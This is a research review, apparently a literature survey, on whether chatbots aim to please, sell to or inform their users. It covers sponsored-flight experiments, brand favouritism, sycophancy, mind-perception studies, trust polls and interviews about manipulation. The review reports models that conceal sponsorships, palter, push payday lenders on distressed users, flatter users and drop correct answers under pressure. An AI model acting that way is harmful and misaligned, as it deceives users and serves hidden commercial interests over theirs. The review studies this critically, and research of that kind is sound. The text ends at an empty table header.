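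In another experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and on average they didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight as better, but it left out the sponsorship 98% of the time. A user who was only listening for a pushy tone would have had no reason to suspect that the flight was sponsored.

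Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment with ten open models and two older OpenAI models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% and 53.0% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero. A system with a firm aim to sell would presumably keep recommending the sponsored flight after such a request. These models seem to have no settled preference for the sponsor, and to favour it only if the user doesn't ask for something that interferes.

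The company's instructions can be less effective than the user's. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, even when instructed in the system prompt to act only in the customer's interest. Some models will also promote a product that is bad for the user. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to promote payday lenders, both did so in all 200 conversations with a user in financial distress.

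These percentages depend on details that readers of the papers would never see. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt at the flight experiment, the AI judge used up its allotted text on reasoning and returned no verdict. This produced a sponsored rate of 4.7%, compared with the roughly 65% implied by the original study. But the main result does not rest on one research group. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) also found that five leading models would promote sponsored books when told to, with similar success.

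### Brand preferences without a sponsor

Models can favour brands even when nobody has asked them to. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an early test, used 660 prompts to try to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour in 14 models that are now old. One kind was making the developer's own company or products look better, which happened in 29% of the relevant conversations on average, ranging from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. Attempts to build a sense of friendship with the user, which Kran and colleagues classed as a way of retaining customers, appeared in 77%.

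Kran and colleagues looked only at the models' answers, so their evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that some models "are explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". A model could learn to praise its maker from the text it was trained on, without anyone planning it.

A newer and much larger test found narrower favouritism. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models for brands in 42 categories. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But the models did not favour their makers' other products. Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

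The models in Parikh's study usually named Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but usually picked Brooks when asked to recommend some and then pick one. In 26 of the 42 categories, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand, and it was often a smaller or more specialist one, such as Firefox instead of Chrome. No sponsor was involved, and models from every major company made the same switch, though a user might well suspect that Brooks had paid for it.

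The models' preference for the recommended brand over the famous one seems to come largely from training. In three open models, preference training made the model more likely to choose the recommended brand by 11 to 24 points. Yet Parikh found only three preferred answers that recommended one of these brands among the 260,000 pairs of answers used in one model's preference training. The same training changed one model's choice of sauce from ketchup to pesto. Parikh suspects that the tastes come from the AI judges that pick the preferred answers, but can't say exactly how. Two of the three models were also in Yang and colleagues' study, where preference training affected sycophancy much less consistently.

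Being unknown puts a brand at a serious disadvantage. In an experiment in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose among ten skincare products with the same price, rating and description. One had a real brand name and nine had invented names, and the models never recommended an invented brand. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) calls this familiarity bias and distinguishes it from popularity bias, a preference for brands with a large market share. A model could have familiarity bias without popularity bias, which would explain how it can ignore unknown brands and still prefer Brooks to Nike.

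A model's country of origin may also affect which brands and cultures it favours. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put more than 2,000 questions to GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek. GPT and Gemini clearly favoured American brands and culture, while DeepSeek was more balanced. Users who notice such a slant are seeing something real, but it isn't proof of a commercial deal with the brands.

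### Being wrong and not caring about the truth

OpenAI's rules make honesty a default, so a user who thinks ChatGPT is meant to tell the truth is right about what the company says it wants. A false answer alone doesn't show that the model departs from that aim, because the model may not be able to give the correct one. Shapira and colleagues treat a mistake as a failure of competence if the model also makes it when the user has expressed no opinion, and as sycophancy if the model makes it only to match the user's view.

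Tests that challenge a correct answer examine the same distinction. In Yang and colleagues' version, which used questions on mathematics and medicine, the finished models abandoned correct answers at rates from 43% to 68%. Ignorance is a poor explanation, since the models had just given the right answer. They might have been unsure, however, and an unsure person can reasonably change their mind when somebody objects. These were also small models, so the rates are weak evidence about the best commercial ones.

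*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found little sycophancy on average, but answers that an AI judge rated as more sycophantic also tended to get lower marks for truthfulness (a correlation of 0.40). This is weak evidence that sycophancy makes a model less accurate, because the judge gave both marks at once and 94% of the answers got the highest possible mark for truthfulness.

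*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studies indifference to the truth, which is what Frankfurt meant by bullshit. It measures this with a Bullshit Index and sorts bullshit into empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading somebody with literally true statements. Its tests include 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback significantly increased bullshit, as one would expect if answers that fool raters earn as much reward as true ones. Having the models reason step by step before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular. On political questions, the models relied most on weasel words.

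Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, is especially hard for a user to catch. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in their flight-booking conversations, even from the models that pushed sponsored flights hardest. A user who checked those facts would not have discovered the bias, because the answers usually left out that an airline was paying for the recommendation.

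The table sets the three beliefs against these results.

| Belief | Where it is right | Where it is wrong | Design or by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's trying to please me" | Many models go along with mistaken claims, especially if they have a profile of the user or the user seems closed to disagreement | Some models almost never do so, and agreeing with a correct claim is not flattery | Mostly a by-product of training, though developers choose the data and the judges |
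| "It's trying to sell me something" | Most models favour a sponsor after a mild hint from the company, often without disclosing it | Models also prefer certain brands when nobody has paid them to | Design when a company gives the instruction, and probably a by-product otherwise |
| "It's trying to tell me the truth" | OpenAI's rules ask for honesty, and models stated flight details correctly even while favouring a sponsor | Some models abandon correct answers under pressure, and many leave out facts that matter | Honesty is a design goal, and lapses come from training or from a company's instructions |

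## Mind-perception studies and the attribution of intentions

A user who thinks a chatbot wants to sell them a lamp assumes that the chatbot, or somebody behind it, can want things. Psychologists study part of this assumption as mind perception, the degree to which people see something as able to think, plan and feel.

### Agency and experience

Researchers give people a list of mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling pain, and ask how much an entity has each one. They then use factor analysis, which finds ratings that tend to rise and fall together, to see whether a few underlying dimensions account for the whole list.

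*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) set the pattern for later studies of this kind. Participants saw photographs and short descriptions of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. According to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*, 2,399 people compared the characters online, two at a time, on one of 18 capacities. Their answers fell along two dimensions. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought, and accounted for another 8%. People gave the robot about as much agency as a small child or a young chimpanzee, and about as much experience as a dead person.

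This division places planning under agency and desire under experience. Someone could therefore see a chatbot as quite good at pursuing a goal and still deny that it wants anything. A user who says "it's trying to sell me something" could mean that the chatbot is pursuing a sale, that it wants one, or both.

Later researchers have proposed one, three or five dimensions of mind perception instead of two. The number matters less here than which dimension includes intentions. That depends on which other capacities people are asked to rate and on the entity they are rating.

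### How much intention people see in AI

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey measures views of AI in nationally representative samples of American adults. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports its first three rounds, with 1,232 people in late 2021 and two separate samples of 1,169 and 1,099 in 2023. In 2023, respondents gave the statement that the average AI has intentions a mean rating of 4.04 on a scale from 0 to 10. The rating had not changed significantly since 2021, although ChatGPT had come out in between.

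One of the 2023 rounds asked specifically about large language models, on a scale from 0 to 100. Thinking analytically scored highest, at 57.7, and having feelings lowest, at 31.9. The questions about goals scored in between, with 42.8 for having their own motivations, 41.6 for deciding their own goals and 44.1 for seeking power. Being friendly with humans scored 51.4.

An average near the middle of the scale could mean that most people see a modest amount of motivation in language models, that the public is split, or that people who have no idea leave the slider near the centre. The last explanation has some support, because 39% of respondents answered "not sure" when asked whether any existing AI was sentient, meaning capable of positive and negative experiences, while 18.8% said yes and 42.2% said no. Participants were also given a definition of robots and AIs as "intelligent entities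 built by humans", which may have raised the ratings.

Comparing AI with familiar things makes the ratings easier to interpret. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans each rate a random half of 26 entities: 14 AI systems and 12 others ranging from a rock to an adult human. To measure agency, they asked two questions: how far the entity could make plans and work towards goals, and how far it could exercise self-control.

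Every AI system scored above the inanimate objects on agency. Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, scored highest among the AI systems, about the same as a chicken. Participants rated ChatGPT the same as a rock on the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. They were more willing to hold AI systems responsible for harm, and rated a self-driving Tesla about as responsible as a chimpanzee. They rated a corporation as more responsible than any of the AI systems. This is consistent with the possibility that people who suspect a chatbot of trying to sell them something are thinking of the company behind it, although the study didn't ask about suspicions.

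*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) reports that 67% of 300 people in the United States attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT. In the AIMS survey, however, only 10% of respondents said that ChatGPT was sentient, as Ladak and colleagues note.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the questions. The 67% includes anyone who attributed even a little consciousness to ChatGPT, while the AIMS respondents chose between yes, no and not sure after reading a definition that mentioned happiness and suffering. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* adds that lay people don't understand consciousness the way a neuroscientist would. It also reports that more frequent users of such tools attributed more consciousness to them. Frequent use might lead people to see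 a mind in ChatGPT, or people who already see one might enjoy talking to it more.

Consciousness is different from having an aim, though people may connect the two. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, described consciousness as related to the abilities to plan, act intentionally and control oneself. Someone could still believe that ChatGPT is slightly conscious without having any view about whether it is trying to get their money.

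### Machines, tools or companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's views of large language models, not just record them as surveys do. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI or computing to watch one of three videos or no video. They had preregistered the design and main analysis.

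Each video was based on one of Dennett's three stances. The machine video used the physical stance and explained how a model predicts the next word. The tool video used the design stance, listing uses for language models and giving tips for getting better answers. The companion video used the intentional stance and compared talking to a model to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". All three were under five minutes long, had the same narrator and gave a similar account of how models learn from data. Participants then rated language models on 40 capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable).

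The ratings formed three groups, which Chen and colleagues call cognitive, emotional and physiological.

| Capacities | After the companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

"Having intentions" fell into the emotional group, along with having free will, holding beliefs and being self-aware, so participants' ratings of it were more closely related to their ratings of feeling than of calculating. The companion video raised the group's average rating by about half a point, but the average stayed close to the bottom of the scale. The effect on intentions alone could have been larger or smaller. Chen and colleagues had planned to use categories from earlier research but instead derived the groups from their own data, so another study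 might group intentions differently.

When Chen and colleagues excluded the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, the effect persisted for the other 35, so participants weren't only repeating the script. The machine and tool videos did not lower ratings compared with no video, perhaps because the emotional and physiological ratings were already low. Watching any of the videos, including the one that called language models "social and intelligent beings", made people more confident in their ratings.

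These ratings are much lower than those in the AIMS survey. The AIMS score of 4.04 out of 10 for intentions is 40% of the way up the scale, while 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 7 is only 19%. The emotional group includes many capacities besides intentions, but this can't fully explain the gap. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants, they asked about only five emotional capacities (intentions, free will, thoughts, beliefs and self-awareness), and the average was still only 2.19. The samples also differed in education. In the first experiment, 94% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with little more than a third of AIMS respondents.

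The second experiment confirmed the effect of the companion video. It also showed that people rated language models as less intelligent than before. Across the ten capacities that both experiments covered, the average rating for cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 in nine months, while the average for emotional capacities hardly changed.

Seeing a model's answers can also raise or lower the ratings. Ladak and colleagues cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT higher on agency and experience after seeing its replies to three short prompts. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, some participants first answered factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta. This lowered the cognitive ratings among those who had watched the companion or tool video, probably because half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves.

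### When an AI seems to be joking

Ratings depend on what people are willing to say and on how they understand a phrase like "having intentions". Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, used a less direct measure. Somebody says, "I ate fried chicken all day today", and gets the reply, "You ate so healthily!" To take the reply as irony rather than a mistake, a reader has to assume that the speaker knows it is false and means something else by it.

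Rao and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 59 native Mandarin speakers as they read short dialogues of this kind. Both groups read the same text, but the researchers told 30 participants that both speakers were human and the other 29 that an AI companion had written the replies. In half of the key dialogues, the literal meaning of the reply fit because the first speaker had been eating salad.

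Afterwards, participants reread the dialogues and explained any replies that didn't fit. Irony was the most common explanation in both groups, but they chose it less often for the AI (634 times) than for the human (842 times). They attributed the mismatch to misunderstanding 455 times for the AI and 177 times for the human. When they judged a reply ironic, they were about as likely to call it sarcastic rather than humorous whether the AI or the human had supposedly written it.

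A third option, politeness, is especially relevant to sycophancy, because a flatterer might tell someone who has eaten fried chicken all day that they eat healthily. Participants gave politeness as the explanation 102 times for the human and 40 times for the AI, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If the difference is real, people may tend to see an undeserved compliment from a chatbot as a failure to understand, even though preference training can produce such compliments.

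Rao and colleagues used electrodes on the scalp to compare the brain's response to the key word ("healthily") in ironic and literal dialogues. Two of the differences were smaller when readers believed an AI, rather than a human, had written the reply. One came about a fifth of a second after the word appeared, when readers first register that something doesn't fit, and measured 0.21 microvolts for the AI and 0.50 for the human. The other, called the P600, came roughly half a second or more after the word and measured 0.35 microvolts for the AI and 0.62 for the human. Researchers associate the P600 with rejecting a literal meaning and finding an intended one. Rao and colleagues conclude that people take only a partial intentional stance towards AI.

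The P600 is weaker evidence for this than the explanations participants chose. Among the 29 people in the AI group, the P600 difference was also smaller in those who considered AI more trustworthy or sincere. Rao and colleagues interpret a small response as less searching for an intention when they compare the AI with the human, but as easier understanding when they compare trusting readers with sceptical ones. Both interpretations may be right, but then the size of the response alone is not enough to tell how much intention a reader saw. The study was also small and not preregistered, and its participants read other people's conversations. They might have judged the same remarks differently if a chatbot had made them about their own lives.

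### What the ratings leave out

These studies measure whether people think an AI can intend anything, and seldom which aim they think it has. The AIMS questions about seeking power and being friendly come closest, but they concern what language models are capable of, not what a particular chatbot is trying to do in a conversation. None of the questions separates users who think a chatbot intends to inform them from users who think it intends to sell them something. The companion video suggested a motive by describing a friend who cares, but the survey afterwards included no question about it. A different kind of experiment, in which users are told that a chatbot has caring or manipulative motives, addresses perceived motives more directly.

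A low rating doesn't rule out that a user attributes goals to the chatbot either. The lamp shop's customer could give the chatbot the lowest possible score for intentions and still believe, correctly, that the shop had told it to promote lamps. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems have none.

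Researchers also can't mark the ratings right or wrong, because philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have intentions at all. *AI models as consciousness attributors* similarly argues that the cues that sway people's judgments about consciousness don't necessarily correspond to whatever would make a system conscious.

None of these studies tested whether people who see more mind in a chatbot are better or worse at judging its aims. Either is plausible. Someone who sees a mind may be more likely to wonder why the chatbot mentioned a lamp than someone who sees only a machine. But a person who thinks of the chatbot as a caring friend may assume its motive is kind and not consider others. Researchers could test whether people who give higher mind ratings have a higher or lower d′ for spotting chatbots with secret instructions to sell.

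The closest evidence concerns trust. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found that attributing mental states to a model and judging it intelligent were related to trust in different ways. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that people who see more mind in a model do not necessarily trust it more. In their first experiment, people who had watched the companion video trusted language models' output less than those who had watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7). In the second, people who gave higher cognitive ratings agreed with Theta's answers more often, but agreement was not clearly linked to the ratings that included intentions.

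A chatbot's flattery may not affect how much people see it as having a mind. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had language models play the users in thousands of conversations with assistants. Instructing an assistant to be sycophantic barely changed how often the simulated users treated it as having a mind. Yan and colleagues leave it to human studies to test whether real people behave the same way. If they do, people's ratings of an assistant's mind would be little help in judging whether it had flattered them.

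Seeing a chatbot as a machine does seem to make people more wary of answers that contradict each other. After the machine video, participants agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its self-contradictory ones, a bigger drop than in the other groups. But contradictory answers were no more likely to be wrong, because Chen and colleagues had made half of each kind correct. Across all the groups, participants answered correctly about 45% of the time whether or not Theta had contradicted itself.

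## Polls on whether chatbots act in their users' interest

People who see very little mind in a chatbot can still expect it to be on their side. Several polls come close to measuring this expectation by asking whether people trust chatbots to act in their interest and whether they trust the companies behind them.

### The Global Dialogues

The main international source is the Global Dialogues, a series of surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI. Each survey in 2025 questioned about 1,000 people from around 70 countries. Participants rated how far they trusted AI chatbots to act in their best interests, and how far they trusted AI companies to do what is right. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that people trusted the chatbots but not the companies in three separate rounds.

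Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, gives the most detailed figures. The middle column here is 100% minus the other two.

| | Trust | Neither | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 56.6% | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| AI companies | 34.6% | 28.5% | 36.9% |

Chatbots also did better than faith and community leaders, whom 44.2% trusted. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher.

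The Collective Intelligence Project describes its sample as stratified and representative, but 1,000 people from 70 countries is only about 14 per country. Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, or about 1,000 each. Participants in the Global Dialogues also seem unusually keen on AI. Two-thirds use it for emotional support at least once a month. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), of the Pew Research Center, found that only 10% of American adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between countries, but the Global Dialogues results probably describe heavy chatbot users better than they describe the world's population.

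### Which number belongs to which question

Accounts of the Global Dialogues give several different figures for trust in chatbots, and attach one of them to two different claims.

| Figure | Claim | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Trust their chatbot to act in their best interest | Three, four and six combined (March, May and August 2025) |
| 55% | Trust AI chatbots | The 2025 index, covering a year of surveys |
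| 56.6% | Trust AI chatbots | Not stated, but probably four |
| 58% | Trust their chatbot to act in their best interests | Four (May 2025) |
| 58% | Trust chatbots more than elected representatives | The 2025 index, but probably the round-four figure reworded |

Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in round four, 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) also gives 58% for chatbots, and 35% for AI companies. Agnew's post covers many of the same topics as round four, such as romantic relationships with AI, so her 56.6% may have been calculated from the same answers.

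The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. This differs from the round-four figure, because someone who trusts both equally would count towards that figure but not towards this one. Somebody probably condensed "58% against 28%" into "more than". Those two percentages imply only that at least 30% of participants trusted chatbots and didn't trust elected officials. When the project asked directly whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives, only 37% agreed.

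The 50% figure comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* and pools three rounds, according to a footnote. If round four was at 58%, the other two must have averaged about 46%. With around 1,000 people in each round, a 12-point difference is too big to be chance. Round four was about relationships between people and AI, and its other questions may have made participants feel warmer towards chatbots. Alternatively, one of the published figures may be wrong.

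It is also unclear how the same project arrived at its 55% average for the year, which the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* repeats. The two averages may cover different rounds or treat undecided people differently. On any of these figures, at least half of participants trusted chatbots, while only about a third trusted the companies.

### Confidence in AI companies

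In a survey of 5,119 American adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, Pew asked how much confidence people had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". It did not ask a matching question about chatbots' loyalty.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| A great deal | 2% |
| Quite a bit | 6% |
| Some | 25% |
| Not too much | 38% |
| None | 21% |
| Not sure | 6% |

In Pew's poll, 8% of Americans were confident, or 33% if those with "some" confidence are counted. The second figure is close to the Global Dialogues' result for AI companies, but the match doesn't mean much because the questions and populations were so different. Pew's question also covered companies that only use AI, so a respondent may have been thinking of, for example, an insurer that uses it to reject claims.

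Overall, the answers had barely changed since August 2024. Democrats and Republicans had hardly differed then in their confidence in companies, but in 2026, 65% of Democrats lacked confidence, compared with 53% of Republicans.

Distrust of AI companies extends beyond America. Craig Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI companies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and the United States that also found distrust of the executives who promote AI.

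*Almost Everyone Has Tried AI. But Do Americans Trust AI?*, a poll by the company Howdy, found a split like the one in the Global Dialogues. It found a 26-point gap between Americans' trust in the quality and consistency of AI output and their belief that AI companies have their best interests in mind. But this compares the tool's competence with its maker's motives, and people could give the same pair of answers about a well-made car from a company they dislike.

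### Trusting the tool but not its maker

Agnew's totals don't establish the Collective Intelligence Project's claim that "the same people who trust AI systems deeply distrust AI companies". At least 22% of participants trusted chatbots without trusting AI companies, since 56.6% trusted chatbots and 34.6% trusted the companies. But those people could all have been neutral about the companies rather than distrustful, because 28.5% of participants neither trusted nor distrusted the companies. Some people surely did trust chatbots and distrust the companies, but only the individual answers can show how many.

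Those who do hold both views may be making a mistake, because the company decides much of what the chatbot tries to do. Schneier on Security's *Can You Trust AI?* (2023) gives the example of a holiday-planning chatbot that might choose an airline or hotel because it is best for the traveller, or because the chatbot's maker gets a kickback. The traveller has no way to know which. In Wu and colleagues' later flight-booking experiment, most models favoured the sponsor after a mild hint in the system prompt.

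The split may also be reasonable, because people have used the chatbot and seen whether it helped, while most of them know the company only from the news. Among the chatbot users in Pew's survey, 58% said chatbots make them better informed and 10% said chatbots make them less informed. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that expertise, predictability, ease of use and transparency mattered most to users' trust, and that general reputation was among the qualities that mattered least.

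People may also distrust a company for reasons that have little to do with its chatbot's advice. In Pew's survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Someone with that worry could reasonably say that AI companies don't do what is right and still think their chatbot gives sound advice about a tax form.

Companies also have a commercial reason to give good answers. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University survey of 1,505 American adults, including 1,163 users of language models, conducted from May 14 to 18, 2026. About half of the users (51%) said they had abandoned a chatbot because of poor or inaccurate performance. A greedy company may therefore still build a useful assistant to keep its customers.

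But that pressure only works on faults that users notice. Two-thirds of the users in the Elon survey said they checked chatbots' accuracy against other sources. This would catch a wrong departure time but not a sponsorship that the chatbot leaves out. Good experiences are decent evidence that a chatbot is competent at the tasks people have tried, but much weaker evidence that nobody is paying for its recommendations. The split is therefore reasonable as a judgment of past help but risky as a guide to what to buy.

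Experience may also make people more comfortable without making them better judges. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, while people who understood the technology better were more cautious. Participants did not trust ChatGPT to cite references, but their rating of its ability to do so was a strong predictor of their overall trust.

### What polls ask about pleasing, selling and accuracy

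No major poll appears to have asked people directly whether chatbots tell them what they want to hear, push products or try to be accurate. Some poll questions come close to asking about one of these.

Ipsos' *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more* reports that 63% of Americans surveyed thought ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less, while 36% thought ads would simplify their shopping. Ipsos surveyed 1,085 adults on January 27 and 28, 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI*. Because the question was about how ads would affect trust, it doesn't show how many people already suspect that a chatbot's recommendations are sales pitches. The Global Dialogues figures date from 2025, before ChatGPT carried ads, and trust in ChatGPT may have changed since.

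*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Separate questions covered whether AI "Validates my feelings" and whether it "Cares about my well-being". Many people like to have their feelings validated and may think they deserve it, so agreeing with the first statement would not amount to accusing AI of flattery. In the Global Dialogues, 44.5% of participants reported feeling more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI, and 4.8% reported feeling less certain. A sycophantic chatbot could produce that result, but so could an accurate one that confirmed what people already had right.

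In the Elon survey, 22% of users said they had felt manipulated while using chatbots. An earlier Elon poll of 500 people put the figure at 21%, according to *Humans increasingly like LLMs but trust is another matter*. The share has stayed about the same, even though many more people now use chatbots. But the figure doesn't show what those users thought the chatbot was trying to do, whether they blamed the company, or which of them had actually been manipulated. Some of the other 78% may have received a sponsored recommendation without noticing.

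Poll questions about whether chatbots tell the truth mostly concern errors. Among the Americans in Pew's survey who don't use chatbots, 45% gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason and another 30% as a minor one. Someone can expect a chatbot to get things wrong without thinking it has any aim besides informing them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. That result describes what people say they want, and they may or may not believe their own assistants are truthful.

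### What trust does and doesn't measure

The answers depend heavily on what people take "trust" to mean. In Ipsos' *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway*, two in three AI users agreed with the statement in the title. Yet in a separate question, most people familiar with AI trusted it to be accurate and unbiased. The largest share, 89%, trusted it to be fast, but that has little to do with its motives.

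Answers also depend on what people are asked to trust. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), 63% of Americans surveyed said they trusted AI in general "a little" or "not at all". "AI" could bring to mind a job-screening program or an autonomous weapon. Some accounts of the Global Dialogues instead use the phrase "their chatbot", which suggests a particular product that the person has chosen and probably likes.

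Researchers often combine competence and motive in a single score. The trust index in *From tools to thieves* (2025) averages three beliefs: that AI will produce accurate output, that it will have a positive effect on most people, and that it will be safe to use. None of them is about loyalty to the user. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses the AIMS survey, includes a good question about motive, which is whether people trust the creators of language models to put "safety over profits". But it averages the answers with those to a question about whether creators can control all versions of their AI. A person who thinks the creators mean well but have lost control could get the same score as one who thinks they are greedy and in full control.

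Even the most promising phrase in the Global Dialogues, "act in your best interests", may not measure what people believe about an AI's motives. Tech and Social Cohesion notes that most participants did not believe AI genuinely cares about them. Many of those who trusted it may have meant only that using it tends to turn out well.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, has a better-worded questionnaire, with separate items on whether AI assistants give competent advice, whether they have their users' best interests in mind, and whether they are "honest about what they are trying to do". A researcher could compare the answers to find people who think chatbots are competent but don't have their users' best interests in mind.

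Poll questions about whether AI assistants act in their users' interest have no single correct answer to check responses against, because they ask about assistants in general. Someone who agrees that assistants have their users' best interests at heart might be roughly right about a model that almost never goes along with mistaken claims, but wrong about the same model when its system prompt includes an airline's sponsorship.

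## Interviews, focus groups and forum posts about what chatbots are after

In interviews, focus groups and online forums, people can explain in their own words what they think a chatbot is trying to do, instead of choosing from a poll's prewritten answers. Some of their explanations are specific enough to check.

### How people put a theory together

In their focus groups, Li and colleagues found that lay people's theories covered three areas: where a chatbot gets its knowledge and how it works, what it is like, and what users expect of it. None of these is specifically about aims, though an idea about a chatbot's character can easily imply an aim. People built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own chats and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. Any of these methods can mislead. Someone who takes "machine learning" literally,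 for instance, may think a chatbot learns from every conversation as it happens.

The words people use can also make their theories sound more definite than they are. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, a report from a news and technology research centre, describes interviews with people in the United States and India who use chatbots to follow the news. They had no clear vocabulary for how a chatbot produces an answer, so they used human terms such as "thinking". Someone who says a chatbot "wants" something may similarly have no better word.

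Some of CNTI's interviewees worried that chatbots were biased, while others thought them less biased than other sources. Neither group knew much about chatbot bias. Interviewees tended to check an answer if it contradicted their assumptions or if the stakes were high. They would have had little reason to check a sycophantic answer when the stakes were low, because it would agree with their assumptions.

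### Which cues give manipulation away

The lamp recommendations at the start of this account come from one of 11 scenarios that Shi and colleagues showed to 34 people aged 18 to 29, who had all used a language model at least five times in the past month. Each scenario was based on a real incident and had two replies to the same message, one manipulative and one neutral, in random order. The interviewers didn't reveal that one reply was manipulative, but each time they first asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

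Of 34 people, 31 objected to the lamp recommendations, the same number who objected to a chatbot that played a Disney princess and became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old. A chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor made 29 people suspicious. Only 19 objected to a needlessly long answer about a simple coding bug, and 17 to excessive flattery.

The totals are less clear. Shi and colleagues report that people recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 comparisons (83%), but they also report that the average person recognised about 7.5 of the 11 cases (68%). They also give two counts for flattery, 17 and 25. The higher figures may include people who agreed only after the interviewer had defined the type of manipulation.

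Participants who noticed manipulation usually did so because the assistant broke their expectations, for example with products nobody had asked for, a political slant, a fake licence number or sudden personal questions. Past experience helped some of them. One distrusted the lamp list because an assistant had once answered a request for product advice with "some random Amazon links".

Participants found manipulation harder to notice when it looked like good manners. One woman found it "heart-warming" when the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, and felt deceived only after reading the more responsible reply. In the flattery scenario, the chatbot gave an inflated estimate of the user's IQ, and another participant said she would simply assume it was right and that she was in the top 1–2%. Others paid little attention to the tone once they had their answer, or doubted their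 own judgment. One said a chatbot's personal question had crossed a line but didn't call it manipulative.

The lamps were an easy case because the user hadn't asked for products. In Wu and colleagues' flight-booking tests, the user wanted to buy a ticket, so a recommendation sponsored by an airline would not have seemed out of place.

Some people also recognise that a chatbot is trying to please them and don't mind. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Among those who recognised the flattery, 8 of 25 preferred the flattering reply, while 1 of 31 preferred the reply with the lamps.

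These results probably overstate how much people notice in everyday use. The interviewers asked about manipulation 11 times, and participants could compare each manipulative reply with a plain one. The recognition figures also cover only the manipulative replies, so they don't measure how often participants mistook plain replies for manipulative ones.

### Whom people blame

After each scenario, the interviewers asked participants who saw manipulation who was responsible for it.

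| Scenario | Company | Model | User |
|---|---|---|---|
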